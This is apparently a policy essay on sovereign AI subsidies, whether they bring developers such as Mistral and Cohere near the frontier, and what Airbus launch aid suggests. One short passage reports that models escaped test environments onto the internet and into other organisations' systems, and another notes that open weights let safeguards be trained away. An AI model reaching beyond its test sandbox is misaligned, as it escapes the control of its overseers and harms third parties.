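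The most detailed version comes from Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The group has 29 members, from institutions including Oxford and the Canadian institute Mila, and one of them is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Under their plan for joint development by "bridge powers", the member countries would pool three things:

- **Computing power.** Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can share a bill that none could keep paying alone.
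- **Researchers.** The project would recruit from abroad with high salaries, large computers and a commitment to responsible development.
- **Data.** Members would share the cost of expert labelling and contribute specialised data that is not on the open internet.

A few core sites would do most of the work, and members would share the costs and the rights to use the results. Members would oversee the project, but its leaders could make decisions without waiting for consensus. Abecassis and colleagues think the project would give its members more bargaining power in international negotiations even if it never overtook the American companies, and would stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone. They also expect it to encourage safer practice elsewhere, because other developers would have to compete with it for scarce researchers.

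The plan's most basic assumption is that enough money and chips will be available. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are unreliable and cite a forecast by Amodei that a training run would cost $5–10 billion in 2026, compared with their own projection of $1.15 billion for that year. If he was right, the costs could be several times higher than they project.

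The plan relies on existing European supercomputers and five planned "gigafactories" for computing power, with more than 100,000 AI chips in each gigafactory by 2027. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. If each new European chip counts as one H100, the five gigafactories would give Europe roughly half of what the United States had in October 2025. Newer chips are more powerful than the H100, but the American total will also have grown by 2027. The plan is meant to end dependence on Washington, but it would still depend on Washington for hardware because it assumes that American companies will keep selling the chips.

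The project would try to make up the difference with better algorithms. Abecassis and colleagues point to Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which spent less than the leaders and reached results "below but comparable to frontier models". These examples show that a clever follower can get close cheaply, but not that it can catch up, or keep up once it has, while the leaders use their own AI to speed up research.

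The claim about researchers is also weaker than it looks. The group connects 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers to countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who were born in those countries and now work in the United States or China. The project would have to persuade many of them to move.

None of this supports most of the subsidies governments actually pay. Abecassis and colleagues expect separate national champions to spend heavily, duplicate infrastructure and still stay behind the frontier. By their reasoning, Canada would gain more influence by putting its money for Cohere into a common project instead.

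The strongest reply is that governments have cheaper sources of leverage. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that replicating frontier-scale capability is "neither feasible nor necessary for most countries". It advises governments to become indispensable in some other part of the industry, such as energy, specialised data, talent or regulatory standards. In one of its examples, the United Arab Emirates got access to advanced American computing power in exchange for accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

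A country also does not need a frontier model to take part in international talks on AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that all 193 UN members were invited to a dialogue on the subject in Geneva in the summer of 2026. At the G7 summit in Évian, however, executives of frontier AI companies, who control the technology, sat at the leaders' table. A government with its own frontier developer would have one of those executives on its side.

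A government with a developer close to the frontier has leverage because its refusal could spoil an agreement. It might use that leverage to demand stricter testing or an exemption for its own company, and the European statements of September suggest the exemption is more likely. Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would make it harder for anyone to withhold the technology from the rest. That would protect small members from being cut off, but it could also make a dangerous model harder to hold back.

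European leaders disagree about whether they need this leverage. In October, Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and the head of DeepL, a German translation company, agreed with him. Von der Leyen argued instead that the gains come from using frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

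### A more careful newcomer

Some people hope that a new developer would be safer than the existing ones and show that caution can succeed. Anthropic is the obvious precedent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that he and his future co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. His interviewer called the company they founded "mission-first", but noted that a cynic would dismiss the mission as marketing. Anthropic later committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. If a government had refused on principle to support any new developer in 2021, it might have kept out the company that now argues hardest for pacing.

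The same history also supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic began as a careful newcomer and became one of the companies setting the pace. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet during tests and got into other organisations' systems. A researcher who resigned that September accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without Anthropic, so the precedent is weak evidence for either conclusion.

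A public project might have an advantage that Anthropic lacked. Abecassis and colleagues point out that their proposed partnership would have no duty to pursue quick profits or market share, so it could put safety first. But it would have to satisfy ministers, who might want results before an election. Governments also tend to choose recipients for reasons other than safety. Canada, for example, secured commitments from Cohere on jobs and headquarters, but these don't cover how carefully the company handles its models.

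A careful newcomer still adds some risk. Suppose each of three leading developers has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. A fourth developer with a chance of only 1 percent raises the total to 15.1 percent. The newcomer makes the world safer only if it lowers the risk from each of the other three below about 4.7 percent. It might achieve this small reduction by proving that a safety technique works or by hiring researchers who insist on one. If it instead frightened the leaders into moving faster, its own caution would do little to offset the added risk.

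### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer, at least in part:

1. Do subsidies bring developers close to the frontier, or do the recipients stay about as far behind as before?
2. When a follower catches up, does it accept the rules that already bind the leaders, or does it fight them?
3. Does an agreement become more likely to break with each additional member, or does it depend mainly on the few strongest?
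4. Do leaders take more risks when a follower gets closer, and does it matter how careful that follower is?
5. Did the accidents of 2026 result from carelessness at particular companies, or would any developer with equally capable models have had them?
6. Are developers with state support slower to adopt safety practices than those without it?
7. Do governments that own or fund a developer use their influence to seek stricter rules or exemptions?
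8. Can a government make safety a condition of its money and enforce that condition once the company has become a national champion?

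## Have subsidies brought AI developers near the frontier?

Outside China, no developer has reached the frontier because of a subsidy. Mistral has come closest, but its best model is well behind the leading American ones, and private investors led its largest funding rounds. Several Chinese developers are closer and receive state support, though nobody has shown how much of their progress depends on it.

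### What governments pay for

Canada's stake in Cohere is the clearest case of a government paying for better models. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in the country by 2030 and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there, in return for an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion. It will also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest in research partnerships and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages and expects regular progress reports. None of these commitments sets a standard for Cohere's models, so the company could meet them all without getting any closer to the frontier.

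Public support for Mistral is harder to separate from private investment. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one of the two co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission to keep large technology companies from having to raise money abroad. The round was therefore partly public, though the fund probably supplied a minority of the money because it has to serve other companies too. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the aim was to train "bigger and faster models", according to *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (Kobie, 2026), so both the public and the private money were meant to help Mistral catch up.

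In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five consortia to compete to build national models, with a budget of about ₩530 billion (roughly $380 million). It planned to drop the weakest in successive reviews until two remained. Entrants have to train their own models from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, whose model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The SK Telecom consortium trained its model on between 1,024 and 1,536 of the company's own Nvidia H200 chips, according to CNAS, and released it under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it commercially.

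India and the European Union mostly pay for computing power that many users share. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, somewhat under half of it for computing that start-ups and researchers can rent below the market price. The EU's network of "AI factories" gives companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. One of them, a planned centre in Galicia with a budget of $97.1 million, specialises in human, animal and environmental health. A start-up could use such a centre to train a general-purpose model, but a shared machine with a health mandate is poorly suited to competing with OpenAI. The planned gigafactories would be better suited to that.

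Chinese cities also subsidise computing. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that Beijing's municipal government commits 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to computing subsidies for companies that work with large AI models, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. They describe the subsidies mainly as a way to make fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a particular use) cheaper. Cheaper fine-tuning helps the customers of model developers at least as much as the developers.

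In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, and released it with its training data and methods in September 2025. Its makers wanted a transparent, lawful model that covered more than a thousand languages, and they weren't trying to overtake other developers.

The CNAS figure of 21 projects that train models from scratch covers all these kinds of effort. To enter the index, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and material public investment. CNAS counts projects, so the number of companies may differ. The figure shows that governments are paying more developers to learn to train models, but it doesn't measure how many have caught up with the frontier.

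### A fraction of the leaders' budgets

Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $91 billion. Canada's stake, a little over US$1 billion to be paid over several years, is less than 2 percent of Meta's spending for that one year. The Korean competition's budget is about half of one percent of Meta's spending. These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Meta and Alphabet also buy data centres for advertising, video and cloud customers. But even if only a tenth of Meta's spending went into developing models, it would be about six times Canada's stake.

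In the CNAS index, ten countries provide about nine tenths of publicly disclosed investment, and two of them, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, provide nearly two thirds. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Some of these totals include plans that governments have announced but not yet funded.

Large AI subsidies don't always go towards catching up with the leading developers. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about as many chips of that generation as Mistral used to train its newest model. Abu Dhabi's chips are for training and running AI for its government and for regulated industries, but the emirate could still assign them to a general-purpose model that competes with the leaders. Anyone measuring the effect of subsidies would overlook that possibility by counting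 subsidised developers and exaggerate it by counting subsidised chips.

### How far behind the recipients are

Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time, on 6 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 chips in its own European data centres.

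Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the preview of Mistral Large 4 a score of 38 on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 64th of 225 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026). In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) called it the best model from outside the United States and China, but open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

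Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index in which 60 percent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Mistral Large 4 fell to 25 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). AI agents write that site's articles, so the figures need a second source. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) supports them, reporting that the finished model, which Mistral released at the end of October, scored 26 and came tenth of the 23 models compared.

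Twelve models with open or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points in the switch to the new tests, and the gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26. One likely reason is that developers train on public test questions, deliberately or because the questions are all over the internet, which inflates their public scores. The new tests might also happen to suit the closed models better.

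Points don't convert neatly into months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the best open models 8–10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Mistral Large 4 trails the best open models, so it is probably at least 8–10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests, if the gap between open and closed models hasn't changed much since the analysis.

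An older measurement suggests this is not much of an improvement. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135. Epoch's series on the frontier shows that OpenAI's o1-mini had reached about 137 eight months earlier, so Mistral was at least eight months behind then too. The uncertainty range for Mistral's score was wide, and the model may have been further behind.

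Mensch, however, told French radio on 8 October that Mistral was "only a few months" from catching up with the American giants, as reported in Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The measurements make this forecast look unlikely. Mistral would need to gain more than 30 points on the new index to match a model that Anthropic had already released. Further training between the preview and the final release raised Large 4 from 28 to 41 percent on a test of computer tasks, but hardly changed its overall score. The leaders will also keep improving during those months.

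Mistral's launch announcement made a more cautious claim than its chief executive did, describing the model as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) concluded that the model could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that its biggest weakness was the cost of running it.

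Cybersecurity may be an exception. Mistral reports that Large 4 was among the top five models on Artificial Analysis's cyber index and scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw. Maier points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused the task, so the result shows little about who is ahead. But Mistral's model can do dangerous work that the leaders' models refuse, and anyone can download it and train away its safeguards. A rule against misuse would therefore have to cover Mistral now, even if an agreement on pacing would not.

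The other recipients are further back. If Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, then Cohere, the Korean consortia and the Swiss all trailed it, at least among the models that Artificial Analysis tested. The size of their training runs points the same way. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by 6. SK Telecom's model has 33 billion active parameters and learned from about 10 trillion tokens:

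6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. The Korean model therefore used about a tenth as much computing power, although it is almost three years newer. Better methods can make up for much of that difference, so the calculation is a better indication of how ambitious the project was than of how capable the model is.

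### Would they have got there without the state?

Additionality depends on how the developer would have done without public money, which nobody can observe, but timing rules out some claims. Earlier funds paid for most of the training of Mistral's Large 4, although the Taiwanese report called the model the first milestone of the company's September funding round. Large 4 took two months to train and appeared on 6 October, so training must have started by early August, a month before Mistral announced the money. Mistral may have spent more freely because it expected the round to close. Cohere has had even less time to turn Canada's investment into a model.

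Private investors were also willing to fund Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, which nearly doubled in the following year. Mistral could probably have replaced the Commission's fund with another investor, though perhaps an American one on terms that European governments would have liked less. If so, the public money changed who owns Mistral more than the quality of its models. The French state's support in 2023 is harder to dismiss, because Mistral was then new and had little to show investors, and small sums at that stage can decide whether a company exists.

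Cohere's case is less clear. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reported that Cohere expects the whole funding round to reach as much as $7 billion. The government would supply about 23 percent of that if the figure is in Canadian dollars and about 16 percent if it is in US dollars. A month earlier, the *Globe and Mail* had described talks about a smaller round of US$2–3 billion, with the government and existing backers taking part (Rieger, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The published facts don't show why the round grew. If Ottawa's commitment reassured other investors, the state's influence is greater than its share of the money, but if Nvidia, Bell and the Schwarz Group would have invested anyway, it is smaller.

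In Korea, SK Telecom itself obtained the most expensive input, and the state paid for other parts of the project. The company might well have trained some model without the grants. It is less likely to have trained one from scratch, because good open models were free, so the competition may have added the skill of training from scratch without adding much capability. Apertus is the clearest case of a model that would not exist without subsidy, since no private investor had a reason to fund it, but it was never meant to reach the frontier.

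These few cases suggest that public money makes the most difference where private investors see no prospect of a return, and those are usually the projects furthest from the frontier. A company with a real chance of catching up can attract private money, so a state that invests in it risks paying for progress that would have happened anyway. An exception could be a developer that has good prospects but needs more money than private investors would risk, and Canada and the Commission seem to believe this is true of their own champions.

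Subsidies may also reduce the number of developers, although critics expect them to increase it. Rieger reports that Cohere is in the final steps of acquiring Aleph Alpha, the German developer whose 2023 funding round had state backing. The acquisition would combine two government-supported developers into one, with a public shareholder that has just given it the means to grow. If this happens elsewhere, sovereign AI spending could produce fewer rivals that are closer to the frontier.

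### Entrants with private money

Some developers have reached or neared the frontier with little or no visible subsidy. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and financed it mainly with money from private investors. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored 147 on Epoch AI's scale, level with OpenAI's o3, released that April. xAI reached that level by spending heavily on chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure it labels speculative and more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5.

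Meta had far more money than any subsidised developer, but its results have been less impressive. On the new Artificial Analysis index, its open model Muse Spark Open and the preview of Mistral Large 4 both scored 25 points. Meta may well keep its best work closed, so this is not a fair test of the company as a whole. Still, Mistral matched Meta's open model with a tiny fraction of Meta's budget, so budget alone seems unlikely to explain who gets ahead.

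DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its chips and researchers. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, scored about 139 on Epoch AI's scale, slightly above xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly ninety times as many.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI score |
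|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Comparing private successes with subsidised followers is somewhat unfair to the followers. Private investors have also backed many AI companies that failed or gave up training large models, but people remember the few that succeeded. Governments have also only recently begun to make large investments. A fair test would compare all the entrants of a given year, with and without public money, but too few have been subsidised for the results to be informative. The private cases do show that new rivals can appear without subsidies, since the leaders would still have faced competition from xAI and DeepSeek if Canada and France had paid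 nothing.

### State help in China

Chinese developers are the most likely examples of subsidies bringing developers near the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers tend to choose benchmarks that favour their own models, and Kimi K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of these.

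In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation. According to its foreword, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which they can sustain with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The foreword also cites an unnamed American developer's assessment that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees wanted Congress to act against Chinese models and support American alternatives, so they had reason to stress both the threat and the role of the state.

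State money that covers losses lets a developer survive low prices, keep its researchers and train the next model without satisfying private shareholders. This may matter more for staying near the frontier than for getting there. By contrast, the published sums for the municipal computing subsidies are small. Beijing's entire annual scheme is worth about what a leading laboratory spends on a few dozen senior researchers.

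The committees themselves attribute much of these developers' apparent progress to copying, which also weakens the case that subsidies brought them forward. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. But subsidies and copying can work together, since a developer needs chips and engineers to use what it copies. American export controls work against subsidies by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so a developer might have benefited greatly from subsidies and still be further behind than it would have been without either policy.

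*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens while state support stays the same, distillation and access to chips probably mattered more than subsidies.

### Cheaper ways to catch up

A developer that wants a good model quickly can download one. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones, although the lag appears longer on private tests. Most countries with model projects train an open-weight model further on local data, which costs a small fraction of training one from scratch. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 sovereign model projects that disclosed their starting point had used Meta's Llama family.

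Because free models are available, a subsidy also has to be judged against the best model that the country could have downloaded without it. By that standard, public money has so far added nothing to the highest level of capability that is openly available, since several Chinese open models score above everything that subsidised developers outside China have built. The subsidies have provided independence, however. Mistral's customers do not depend on Moonshot's next release or its licence, which would matter if Beijing restricted foreign access to its most advanced models, as the joint investigation reports it has considered doing. Korea's rule that entrants must train from scratch is expensive, but it serves the same purpose, because the country would keep the knowledge gained even if it could no longer download foreign models.

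Distillation, which means training on answers collected from a stronger model, can bring a developer closer to the frontier than downloading a model can. It costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers independently. But it requires access to the stronger model, whose owner can close suspicious accounts. It also teaches only what the stronger model can already do, so a developer that relies on distillation alone will stay behind.

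Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same computing power, is the route with the most uncertain limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these advanced the frontier.

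That figure makes the final training run look surprisingly affordable. If a modern chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million chip-hours and cost a little over $80 million. Canada's stake would pay for more than a dozen such runs. On the same assumption, Mistral's 4,000 chips performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in two months, a fifth of Kaplan's ceiling. The gap between Mistral and Anthropic looks much smaller in training operations than in capital spending or test scores.

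But the final training run is only part of the cost. Laboratories also run many experiments to design it, pay researchers very high salaries, buy specialised data and then need far more chips to serve customers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because Amodei wants regulators to use capability checkpoints instead of limits on computing power.

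If Kaplan is right about methods, a subsidy could achieve a lot by helping a developer hire a few researchers who know what the leaders know, but it will achieve little if it buys chips for people without that knowledge. Methods also spread through publications, staff who change jobs and released models, so a follower can sometimes get a good part of the way to the frontier without a subsidy. A modest subsidy at the right moment could therefore take it further than comparisons with Meta's budget suggest.

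### What subsidies can take credit for

A subsidy has brought a developer near the frontier if the developer's best model is within about six months of the leaders and would have been further behind without the subsidy. By this standard, subsidies have not brought any developer outside China near the frontier. Mistral is too far behind, and its more recent public money probably made no difference to how far. By October 2026, the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had all released open models that scored above Mistral Large 4. Some of them may be within six months of the leaders, at least on public tests or in particular skills such as cyberattack. Whether subsidies brought any of them that close depends on how much state money each received and when, and on how much it could have raised privately.

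The first step in the argument that subsidies weaken safety is that they bring developers near the frontier. The evidence for that step is therefore weak for now in the allied countries where the argument about Cohere and Mistral takes place. Several developments could strengthen it, most directly a successor to Large 4 that comes within a few months of the leaders on private tests. Someone would then have to find out whether the Commission's fund or the French state had made the difference. Cohere's next large models may be a better test, because anyone can compare them with the models it built before it received Canadian money.

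Governments could also start spending much more. The planned European gigafactories would let one developer run much larger experiments if their owners reserved the chips for it, but would make little difference to the frontier if thousands of users shared them. Pooling national budgets would also make larger experiments possible, since most countries spend too little to affect the frontier on their own.

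Restraint by the leading developers could matter more than any of this. If they slowed to half speed, a follower 10 months behind could catch up in 20 months. A subsidy that only kept the follower in business for those 20 months would then have brought a new rival to the frontier, even though it never sped up the follower's work. The money governments have already committed could be enough to keep a follower in business that long.

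## What aircraft subsidies did to rivals and to safety rules

Airbus is the best-known follower that governments kept in business until it caught up. We can use its history to test separately whether a subsidy leaves the leaders with more rivals and whether those rivals then fail to agree. The number of large Western airliner makers fell from four to two in the quarter century after Airbus entered the market. The United States and Europe have quarrelled over subsidies for most of the time since, yet their regulators have held each other's aircraft to very similar safety rules.

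### Launch aid and the rise of Airbus

In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the entire cost of developing a European wide-body airliner, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Airbus Industrie, the consortium that built it, was formed in 1970.

Governments financed Airbus mainly through launch aid, a loan that the manufacturer repays with a royalty on each aircraft it sells. For example, a government that lends $1 billion and collects $2 million per aircraft recovers its principal after 500 sales. If the manufacturer sells only 300, the government is $400 million short. Private lenders would charge a great deal to take that risk, and the governments charged less. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, therefore treat launch aid as closer to equity than debt. American Compass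 (2023), a Washington think tank, puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018.

Airbus needed this money to survive its slow start. It delivered its first A300 in 1974 and had delivered only 57 by the end of 1978. It made its first operating profit in 1990, 20 years after its launch. By the early 2000s it was delivering more aircraft than Boeing.

Other subsidised European aircraft did much worse. Baldwin and Krugman's delivery figures include 14 Concordes and 10 VFW 614s, a German short-haul jet whose programme ended when state aid stopped in 1977. Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success mostly to its attention to what airlines wanted. The economist Paul Seabright observed in 2005 that this success had led many people to propose the same policy for other industries (Seabright, in *National and European Champions*). Proposals to apply it to AI should also take into account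 the subsidised aircraft that sold poorly.

### Fewer manufacturers, but not mainly because of Airbus

The three American makers of large airliners in the early 1970s were Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. Lockheed announced in 1981 that it would stop making them, and McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing in 1997. Judging by the timing, Airbus is a more plausible cause of McDonnell Douglas's exit than of Lockheed's. Lockheed's L-1011 competed for the same customers as McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, a similar three-engine jet. Baldwin and Krugman give delivery figures for both.

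| Aircraft delivered | 1973 | 1977 | 1981 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 | 57 | 14 | 23 | 2 |
| Lockheed L-1011 | 39 | 11 | 29 | 4 |
| Airbus A300 and A310 | 0 | 16 | 45 | 48 |
| Boeing 767 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Deliveries of the two American jets fell from 96 in 1973 to 25 in 1977. Even if every A300 customer had bought one of these jets instead, the 1977 total would have been only 41. Baldwin and Krugman conclude that the market was too small for both aircraft and that each company lost heavily by competing with the other. Congress had helped keep both companies in the market by guaranteeing $250 million of loans to rescue Lockheed in 1971. Airbus probably made recovery harder after 1979, when its sales took off.

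Launch aid probably did more harm to McDonnell Douglas, which kept competing for 13 years after its wide-body sales collapsed. Airbus used state loans to develop the A320, which competed with McDonnell Douglas's narrow-body jets, and later the A330 and A340, which competed with its last wide-body. By 1995 Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus accounted for 90 percent of deliveries outside the former Soviet Union, according to *International Trade*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. McDonnell Douglas was the weakest of the three.

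Without Airbus, there might have been only one manufacturer. Baldwin and Krugman argue that the world market never supported more than two makers of closely similar aircraft, and perhaps only one without government help. In a published comment on their work, the economist Catherine Mann objected that McDonnell Douglas might have built a competitor to the 767 if Airbus had not. If so, the subsidy replaced an American second manufacturer with a European one without increasing the number of manufacturers.

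Bombardier's history is similar to that of the German AI developer that Cohere is acquiring. Bombardier developed the C Series, a jet at the small end of Boeing's and Airbus's range, and ran short of money. Quebec invested US$1 billion in the programme, and Canada's federal government added loans. Boeing complained of unfair subsidies, and the US Commerce Department proposed duties of nearly 300 percent, which a US trade tribunal rejected in January 2018. By then Bombardier had agreed to give Airbus a majority of the programme for a token price. Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220. Canadian taxpayers had paid to develop a new competitor to Boeing and Airbus, but their money ended up strengthening Airbus.

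COMAC, a Chinese state company founded in 2008, may become a lasting third manufacturer. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support. Its C919, a competitor to the 737 and A320, carried its first paying passengers in 2023. Few AI subsidies outside China and the United States come close to that amount of support.

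### What the A300 subsidy cost Boeing

To estimate the effect of the subsidy, Baldwin and Krugman modelled competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767. In the model, each company pays $1.5 billion to develop its aircraft, and its production costs fall with experience, by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in total output. Each company chooses how many aircraft to build, taking the other's plans as given. Baldwin and Krugman adjusted the model to match the actual prices and market shares of 1984 and then removed Airbus.

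In their preferred version, a 767 would have cost about $69 million in 1984 without Airbus and $50 million with it. The table gives gains and losses in billions of 1974 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 5 percent a year.

| | Gain to buyers | Other losses | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 in subsidy | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 in Boeing's profits | −2.98 |
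| Rest of the world | 1.81 | None | +1.81 |

The subsidy cost Boeing more than three times what it cost European taxpayers. If something similar happened in AI, modest public spending on a follower could take a lot of revenue from a leader and leave it less money for safety research. ITIF (2018), a Washington technology think tank, argues that subsidised competitors reduce the money Boeing has for innovation on the scale of the 787, on which it spent more than $15 billion before selling one.

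The estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Baldwin and Krugman put the subsidy at $301 million if demand was less sensitive to price and about $2 billion if it was more sensitive. Richard Harris, another economist who commented on their work, pointed out that they assumed Boeing received no subsidy, although many people outside the United States thought military contracts had helped pay for its research. Their model also leaves out McDonnell Douglas, so it cannot show how many manufacturers there would have been.

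### Repeated attempts to limit subsidies

An international agreement of 1979 removed trade barriers on aircraft but did not limit subsidies, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service. In 1989 the United States complained about a German guarantee that protected Airbus against exchange-rate losses. The dispute led to negotiations, and in July 1992 the two sides signed the *European Union Agreement On Trade In Large Civil Aircraft*. Its main terms were:

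- Governments could promise no new direct support for producing aircraft.
- Launch aid could cover at most 33 percent of development costs. The manufacturer had to repay it within 17 years, with interest at the government's own borrowing rate on the first 25 percent and one percentage point more on the other 8.
- The benefit from indirect support, chiefly government-funded research, could not exceed 3 percent of the national industry's annual civil aircraft sales or 4 percent of any one company's.
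- The parties would exchange information every year and consult at least twice a year.

The launch aid cap suited Europe and the research cap suited the United States, but only the first was easy to check. A loan to Airbus appears in a government's accounts, whereas nobody can say exactly how much a military research contract saved Boeing on an airliner. European Voice, a Brussels weekly, reported that European officials accused Washington of declaring no indirect aid. FlightGlobal blames the agreement's eventual failure on the vague definition of indirect aid and the lack of any means of enforcement. The agreement did not cover state share purchases unless they undermined it, so a similar agreement for AI would barely apply to Canada's investment in Cohere.

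The parties also disagreed about which rules applied. Airbus's governments planned to pay $3.6 billion of the $12 billion cost of the aircraft that became the A380. That 30 percent share was within the 1992 cap, but the US argued that the aid also had to satisfy the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1994 subsidy rules. FlightGlobal considered the WTO rules tougher, but Airbus's *EU US Agreement on Large Civil Aircraft 1992* (2021) calls the 1992 limits "significantly stricter".

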